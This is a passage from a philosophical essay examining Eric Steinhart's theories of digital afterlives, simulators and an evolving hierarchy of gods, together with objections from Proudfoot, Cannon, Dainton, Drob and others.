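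Cannon (2016), in *Review of Your Digital Afterlives by Eric Steinhart*, describes the new body as a compression of the best characteristics from every stage of your life. Cannon, a Mormon and transhumanist, is sympathetic to most of this but would consider it immoral to force any "moral enhancement" on people. It is also unclear who decides what is best. Someone might be a devout believer at twenty and a contented atheist at sixty, and the new body cannot be both. If engineers can improve your character while they build your body, you do not need a series of difficult lives to improve it, which removes Hick's reason for such a series.

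Steinhart thinks that nothing is identical to anything at another time, so he does not say that the promoted person is identical to you. On his view, a life is made up of momentary stages, like the stills in a film. These stages are counterparts, meaning that they are distinct but suitably related. You will eat breakfast tomorrow if you have a counterpart who eats breakfast tomorrow, and you will live again if you have a counterpart after your death. In *Conversation with Steinhart on Life after Death*, he tells Sudduth that "nobody survives death", but that you can live again after you die.

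Several civilizations could use your record at once, because every computer above us ultimately contains our universe. If two of the resulting people were both identical to you, they would have to be identical to each other, even though they lived in different worlds and had different experiences. Counterpart theory avoids this contradiction because two different people can both be your counterparts, and you will be each of them.

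Proudfoot thinks Steinhart has exchanged one notorious problem for another. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected to a similar theory of possibility, on which "I might have won" is true because a counterpart of mine won in another possible world. Kripke asked why that should matter to me if the person who won is not me. Proudfoot asks the same about counterparts after death. Steinhart replies that we should give up wanting to stay the same, because a person identical to you would keep your miseries, while a counterpart can have a better life. As Proudfoot points out, this assumes that the better life would be yours, which is the point in dispute.

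A better reply would be that the objection also applies to ordinary survival. If Steinhart is right about time, the person who eats your breakfast tomorrow is only your counterpart, but you still have every reason to buy the food today. So promotion is no worse than ordinary life, provided that the promoted person is related to you as you are related to yourself tomorrow. Nested simulations do supply a causal connection, because the engineers build the new body from the record your life produces. But the engineers also choose which parts of you to keep, and no one makes that choice when you survive from one day to the next.

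Proudfoot also doubts that superhuman counterparts would resemble us enough. On the philosopher David Lewis's classic account, your counterparts are the things most like you in their worlds. Steinhart's later chapters describe infinitely complex people, and Proudfoot says such a person is no more a corrected version of her than an iPhone is a corrected version of a string telephone. Steinhart could answer that each promotion changes you only a little, just as a baby becomes an adult through small changes. But resemblance fades over many steps, so you may resemble your successor at level 1, who resembles the one at level 2, and so on, without resembling the one at level 1,000 at all. If resemblance is what makes someone your counterpart, the later part of the ascent may not be yours. The causal chain does not fade, so Steinhart would do better to rely on that.

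Cannon disagrees more mildly, accepting that no stage of a life is identical to any other but saying that we can still identify ourselves with the whole sequence. I think this answers Kripke's question better than Steinhart does, because later stages are then parts of you, and what happens to them happens to you. But it makes duplicates stranger, because two promoted copies would belong to two sequences with the same earthly beginning, which means two people would be living your life now.

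### Blaming the simulators

Other philosophers have used simulators to defend God against the objection that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being would not allow so much evil. One traditional answer is that people misuse the free will God gave them. This may explain moral evils such as murder, but it does not obviously explain natural evils such as earthquakes and childhood cancers.

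Dainton, in *Natural evil*, suggests that natural evils also result from free choices, those of our simulators. On this view, our world has so much disease because its designers put it there, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* games put in so much violence. Dainton finds an ancient precedent in Basilides, a second-century Gnostic who taught that lesser deities had created a descending series of 365 heavens, with our world at the bottom.

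Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, uses a similar idea against theists. Some theists say they don't need to explain natural evil because they already know that God exists. Johnson replies that this commits them to the "very unpalatable position" that God did not design our universe, which is most likely a simulation.

In the blog post *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, Johnson (2012) lists five possibilities: we will create simulated worlds one day, or else technical limits, ethical objections, lack of interest or our own destruction will stop us. Giving each the same probability makes it 20% likely that we will create simulated worlds, and Johnson puts the chance that we live in one at 20% too. A reader objected that one can get almost any figure by dividing up the possibilities differently. But Johnson's argument does not need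 a high starting probability, because a simulation only has to be likelier than rivals such as a dream or an evil demon.

Dainton says that a convinced theist with no better explanation of natural evil should be almost certain of living in a simulation. Suffering makes a simulation more likely for this theist but less likely for Facal because they compare a simulation with different alternatives. Facal's alternative is a universe that nobody designed, where pointless suffering is no surprise, while the theist's is a universe that a perfectly good God designed directly.

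In *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, Crummett (2020) compares Dainton's solution with two older ones, which blame natural evil on demons or on the biblical Fall of humanity. The Fall has trouble explaining animal suffering, which began hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. An indecisive struggle between demons and angels would be unlikely to leave laws of nature so precisely suited to life. Simulators could have made the universe they wanted, and Crummett suggests that they may have been indifferent rather than kind or malicious.

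*Omission Theodicy* (2025) treats simulations as an unnecessary complication. It argues that free creatures can be blamed for natural evil if they could have prevented it, even if nobody caused it. This explanation is simpler, but it is hard to see who could have prevented an earthquake a hundred million years ago.

Dainton's solution does not fit Steinhart's virtuous engineers, because it works only if the simulators did something wrong. Crummett mentions that the simulators might not have realized we would be conscious, which would make them reckless rather than cruel. But engineers who do not know that we are conscious have no reason to promote us.

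The simulators in Steinhart's 2010 account fit Dainton's view better, but its God does not. Dainton's God directly creates a bottom level of reality with far less natural evil, and free creatures there then build worse worlds. Steinhart's endless series of universes has no bottom level, and his God keeps every universe in it running, so God helps to run our earthquakes as they happen.

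## Why did Steinhart reverse the series, and are the results gods?

Steinhart ended the 2010 paper by doubting its method. His arguments for God worked backwards from our universe to its simulators, then to their simulators, and he remained "suspicious about infinite regressions" even after adding an infinite computer to complete them. He wanted arguments that made progress, as in process theology, which treats God as something that develops. By 2012 he had reversed the series, so that simple gods produce greater ones in a series with a beginning but no end.

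### What was wrong with the regress

In his summary of *Your Digital Afterlives*, Steinhart finds two faults in an endless regress of ever greater deities. The regress has no first deity whose necessary existence could pass down the chain to our universe. Each deity is also more divine than the one it explains, so the further back we go, the more there is to explain.

The infinite computer of 2010 was supposed to make up for the missing first member, but Steinhart never showed that it had to exist. In *On the Plurality of Gods*, Steinhart (2013) compares dependence to the way a virtual machine depends on the machine running it. He now holds that such stacks must end, relying on the medieval rule about simultaneous causes. If he is right, our universe cannot be running on an endless series of computers, with or without an infinite one beyond them.

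The growing burden matters only when an explanation is meant to account for complexity. A baker explains a loaf despite being more complex than it. Steinhart, however, was using designers to explain complexity, and a more complex designer leaves more of it to explain. The biologist Richard Dawkins makes this objection to God, and Steinhart largely accepts it.

### Alpha and its descendants

In *On the Number of Gods* (2012), Steinhart writes that "regressions are easily inverted" and posits a god for every ordinal, each minimally more perfect than all those before it. He also rejects the God he had placed beyond the ordinals two years earlier. He argues that such a God would be incomprehensible and would have to know all the ordinals as one completed whole, which they do not form. He adds that an unsurpassable God should have made an unsurpassable universe, but ours can be surpassed.

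In the 2013 paper, Steinhart argues that our universe is so complex that it needs a designer, as a song needs a composer. He calls this designer our local god. But a mind that can compare possible universes and pick the best must be extremely complex too, so it also needs an explanation. Our best explanation of complexity is evolution, which builds it gradually from simple beginnings. So our god probably comes at the end of a line of gods that began with a simple one.

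Steinhart, in *Gods Evolve*, calls the simplest god Alpha. Three rules generate the rest:

- There is an initial god, Alpha.
- For every god, and every way of making it minimally more complex, it produces a god that is more complex in that way.
- For every endless progression of gods, and every way of minimally surpassing the whole progression, there is a god that surpasses it in that way.

Every god is a computer that runs one universe. Alpha's universe is an empty void. In the 2013 paper, Steinhart imagines a god of low perfection who can make only two-dimensional grids of cells that change by fixed rules, and a better one whose best creation is a universe of bacteria. Our god comes much later in the series, and endlessly many gods come after ours.

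This arrangement gives the series a foundation even where it passes infinity. One god comes after gods 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Any earlier god in its line has a finite number, say a million, and from there Alpha is at most a million steps back. So although the series goes up forever, every path down ends at Alpha, not at our local god. Steinhart's 2013 cosmological argument concludes that our god is the independent thing on which our whole universe depends, but he then says that our god depends on earlier gods.

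It is less clear that there is only one Alpha. In *Gods Evolve*, Steinhart argues that two simple things could not differ in any way, and so would be the same thing. In his 2013 work, he defines a simple god as one with the least complexity a god can have, and leaves the number of simple gods open. Two things can be equally simple in this sense and still differ, as the strings 0 and 1 do.

The comparison with evolution also leaves out much of what makes evolution work. Organisms become better adapted because they vary at random and their surroundings eliminate most of the variants. Steinhart's gods have no surroundings and don't vary at random. He relies instead on recursive self-improvement, the idea that an intelligent computer could improve its own design, become better at improving it, and so on. But a computer that writes a better program already has a machine to run it on, whereas these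 gods must create their successors from nothing.

Steinhart draws support from a theorem by the physicist Charles Bennett about "deep" objects, which are roughly those that take a lot of computation to produce. Bennett proved that deep objects cannot come quickly from shallow ones, except by an unlikely accident. So if a complex god came from a simple one, the process took many steps. The theorem does not show that every complex thing came from a simple one, so a theist can still say that God did not come from anything.

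### Why there is no greatest god

In his 2017 chapter on digital afterlives, Steinhart uses set theory to argue that there is no greatest computer. For every set there is a larger one, the set of all its subsets. A set of three things has eight subsets, for example, and Georg Cantor proved that the subsets outnumber the members in infinite sets too. Since mathematicians define computers in terms of sets, Steinhart concludes that every computer has a greater one above it.

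Size alone may not make a computer more capable, but there is another way to reach Steinhart's conclusion. Accelerating Turing machines can determine whether any ordinary program will stop, but none can determine whether every accelerating machine will stop. A computer that could would be greater, but it couldn't do the same for every computer of its own kind.

This is a good argument against the infinite computer of 2010, but it does not count against the views of theists who do not think God is a computer. It also shows only that greater computers are possible, so Steinhart needs his three rules to conclude that gods actually exist.

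Steinhart compares the hierarchy of gods to the hierarchy of all sets, which is not itself a set. The hierarchy of gods is likewise not a computer. In 2017 he suggested that this hierarchy is God, though he added that some may prefer to call it Nature.

### Running your life again

In the later theory, Steinhart's preferred afterlife is revision, which runs your whole life again from the beginning in a better universe. In *Philosophical Articles*, a list of his work with abstracts, he dates a version of this idea to 2008, two years before the paper on simulators. He likens it to Benjamin Franklin's wish for a second edition of his life, with the faults of the first corrected. Revision can help people who had unhappy childhoods, for example, whereas promotion would leave them with the same past. Cannon acknowledges this advantage but sees no reason why we should have to choose between revision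 and promotion.

Steinhart gives a small example with two lives, A and B. A could improve in two ways, becoming A1 or A2, and B could become B1 or B2. Each life can stay as it was or take either improvement, which makes nine combinations. One of them is the old universe, so there are eight improved ones:

| | B unchanged | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A unchanged** | the old universe | A, B1 | A, B2 |
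| **A1** | A1, B | A1, B1 | A1, B2 |
| **A2** | A2, B | A2, B1 | A2, B2 |

All eight exist, and each has improved versions of its own. Steinhart adds four constraints. Every life in the old universe must have a counterpart in the new one, different lives must have different counterparts, no counterpart may have a worse life than the original, and at least one must have a better life.

These constraints make improvement harder than the example suggests. If A and B wanted the same job and B got it, a new universe cannot simply give the job to A. If your grandparents met because of a war, a universe without the war must bring them together some other way, or you will have no counterpart there.

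The constraints also allow terrible lives to recur. In two of the eight universes, A's life is unchanged. If A died in agony at the age of five, a counterpart of A does so again in both. Those universes have successors in which only B improves, so along some lineages A's life never gets better. If each improvement must be minimal, as it must be for the gods, then presumably only one life changes at a time. In a universe of ten people with two possible improvements each, 18 of the 20 new universes would then repeat any given life unchanged. The constraints guarantee only that no life gets worse, although Steinhart says that lives advance along every lineage.

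Revision also weakens the connection between you and the person who lives again. Engineers could build a promoted body from a record of your life, but a revised life begins in another universe, presumably with no memory of this one. Proudfoot notes that Steinhart describes a causal "pipeline" between counterparts while also calling the universes causally isolated. In the 2013 paper, Steinhart suggests that gods pass down the details of every morally valuable thing to their successors by a kind of causation "deeper than physical", but in *Gods Evolve* he denies that gods have any causal relations with one another.

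### An argument for the rules

Everything now depends on the three rules. In 2017 Steinhart combines them into what he calls the Theogenic Proposition ("theogenic" means god-producing) and gives an ontological argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some propositions are greater than others.
2. The Theogenic Proposition is the greatest of all.
3. Any true proposition is greater than any false one.
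4. There are true propositions, such as that one plus one is two.
5. If the Theogenic Proposition were false, these truths would be greater than it.
6. It would then not be the greatest, which contradicts step 2.
7. So the Theogenic Proposition is true.

Steps 3 and 4 mean that no false proposition can be the greatest. So we cannot know that step 2 is correct unless we already know that the Theogenic Proposition is true, which is what Steinhart is trying to prove. A monotheist could replace that proposition with "there is one perfect God" and use the same steps to prove the view Steinhart rejects.

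Steinhart could reply that he ranks propositions by the greatness of what they describe, whether or not they are true. That would make step 2 more reasonable, but it would undermine step 3, because a false proposition about something great could then outrank a true one about addition.

There may also be no greatest proposition. Steinhart rejects a similar argument for a greatest computer because there is a greater one for every computer, and in 2012 he pointed out that for any set of propositions, one can form a greater set.

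Steinhart has other arguments based on axiarchism, a family of views, including Leslie's, on the creative power of value. In a 2015 report he examined five such arguments by other philosophers. He found that most of their principles were hard to justify and that a well-known objection defeated all five, so he added a sixth. Proudfoot says that in the 2014 book Steinhart concedes that philosophers may find his brief sketch of axiarchism too fuzzy to take seriously.

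### Would the gods be good?

Steinhart's virtuous engineers owed their virtue to a harmonious society. Proudfoot points out that the digital gods cannot become virtuous this way, because each of them is alone. Fear of punishment by higher gods cannot make them good either, because the higher gods cannot reach them.

In the 2013 paper, Steinhart gives a different reason for thinking the gods are good. A god with no desire to produce something better would not reproduce, so every god in our line must have some benevolence. But reproduction does not require good intentions, as bacteria show, and Steinhart's first god is only the simplest one that can reproduce. To argue that the gods always want to do their best, he compares them to mountaineers. Most people who reach high peaks climb with both arms, so by analogy the most likely line of gods has every advantage, including complete benevolence.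 But we have no sample of gods to count, as we do with mountaineers.

A god that does its best might still not do what we want. In the book, Steinhart bases intrinsic value on complexity, and Proudfoot quotes Steinhart's conclusion that the best universes contain "the most suffering" and "the most evil". Proudfoot replies that if this is right, perhaps we should hope for extinction.

It also makes the ban on worse lives less reassuring, since a richer life with far more pain might count as an improvement. Steinhart promises revised lives with fewer illnesses, weaker vices and fairer societies. These are improvements by ordinary standards, but a universe without a certain disease is not obviously more complex than one with it.

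Cannon also doubts that complexity has intrinsic value. He agrees with Steinhart about an endless progression of gods, an idea close to the Mormon theology he grew up with, but he is sceptical about a first god. This disagreement is important because Steinhart reversed the series partly to have a first god.

The suffering in our universe is also evidence about the gods. Steinhart says each god does the best it can, so we cannot blame it for not doing better. This answers the claim that suffering is logically incompatible with God, because none of these gods is perfect. He admits that a weaker objection may survive, since a god who can design physics as complex as ours could probably have made a morally better world.

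### In what sense are the gods natural?

In *Gods Evolve*, Steinhart counts something as natural if an argument from empirically justified premises shows that it exists. He thinks numbers qualify because we need them for our best scientific theories, and that the gods do too, because the arguments for them start from observed facts about our universe.

This definition is very wide. The gods are nonphysical minds that exist outside space and time and create one another from nothing, which is close to what many people mean by "supernatural". Aquinas also argued for God from observed facts, so if his arguments worked, his God would be natural too. A clearer difference is that Steinhart's gods follow exact rules and do not intervene in their universes.

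Steinhart has since become wary of such definitions. In a 2019 chapter, he called naturalists "dogmatic" if they define naturalness by a rule, and "progressive" if they let a research programme like those of the sciences determine what is natural. The definition in *Gods Evolve* is dogmatic in this sense. On the progressive approach, the gods would need a place in such a programme, which the mathematics of possible computers does not provide.

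Steinhart's reason for calling the gods nonphysical also conflicts with Bostrom's picture. He argues that our designer cannot be in another universe, because nothing in one universe can causally affect another. But Bostrom's simulators would causally affect our universe from another one, if their world counts as a separate universe. In *On the Number of Gods*, also from 2012, Steinhart says that if a team of software engineers designed and created our universe, the team is a god.

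Very little of Steinhart's later theory depends on Bostrom. He keeps the idea that a universe is software running on something deeper, which other writers had proposed before Bostrom, but he no longer needs posthuman civilizations, ancestor simulations or a count of simulated people. The case for evolving gods rests on the cosmological and design arguments, which Hume was criticizing in the eighteenth century, so it would be just as strong if we learned that nobody ever runs an ancestor simulation.

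### Are they gods?

In *On the Number of Gods*, Steinhart defines a god as anything that actualizes the best universe or universes in some set of possible ones. By this definition, Zeus is not a god, but a laboratory computer that searches for useful grids of cells could be one if such a grid counts as a universe.

Drob requires much more of a god. A simulator might have made us, and might answer our prayers and give us an afterlife, and still be a child playing a video game. Drob thinks we would have no more reason to worship such a being than to worship a powerful king. Infinite power would not make it worthy of worship, because an infinitely powerful computer could be sadistic. Drob argues that a god worthy of worship must be ultimate in reality and value, and so must be a god for every world, simulated or not. He thinks moral values meet this standard better than any creator, since no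 programmer could make it right to torture children.

Drob criticizes the infinite computer of 2010, but the evolving gods also fail his test. Alpha comes closest to being ultimate in reality, because all the other gods descend from it, but it is also the least perfect. The later gods are more perfect, but they depend on earlier ones and are surpassed by better ones. The whole hierarchy has nothing above it, but it includes every imperfect god and is not a mind.

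A polytheist could reject the test, since many people have worshipped gods who were not ultimate. But those people usually thought their gods could hear them and might help, whereas Steinhart describes his gods as "impersonal machines" that do not enter their universes. He says we can worship them if we can worship algorithms, which Proudfoot calls a very big "if". Proudfoot also asks whether the digital theist is really an atheist "in futuristic clothing".

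Steinhart has labeled his views differently over time. In 2010 he identified God with an infinite computer and also wrote a report defending "Platonic atheism". In 2012 and 2013 he defended "ordinal polytheism". In his summary of the 2014 book he says "there is no God" and calls the tree of gods atheistic, but according to Proudfoot, he says in the book itself that digitalists are "hardly atheists". He defended polytheism again in 2019, this time with new gods born from the ashes of old ones, like the phoenix.

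Steinhart later changed some of his claims as well as his labels. In the book *Atheistic Platonism* (2022), he describes the foundations of reality as "utterly mindless", whereas the gods in his 2013 account were minds. *Atheistic modal realism* (Steinhart 2022) draws on David Lewis, for whom gods are superhuman persons living in other possible worlds. These gods exist contingently, meaning they might not have existed, and the actual world has none. In the 2013 account, every god existed necessarily, and our universe had one.

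In a 2025 paper, Steinhart argues that people can cherish something holy even if it causes suffering. In a chapter now in press, he defends an atheistic Platonism that nevertheless supports "a polytheistic hierarchy of non-theistic deities". On his home page, he calls his system "the Structure" and says that it can take atheistic, monotheistic or polytheistic forms. He has kept the idea that human lives rise through ever higher levels of excellence, but has given different answers about whether minds lie behind them.
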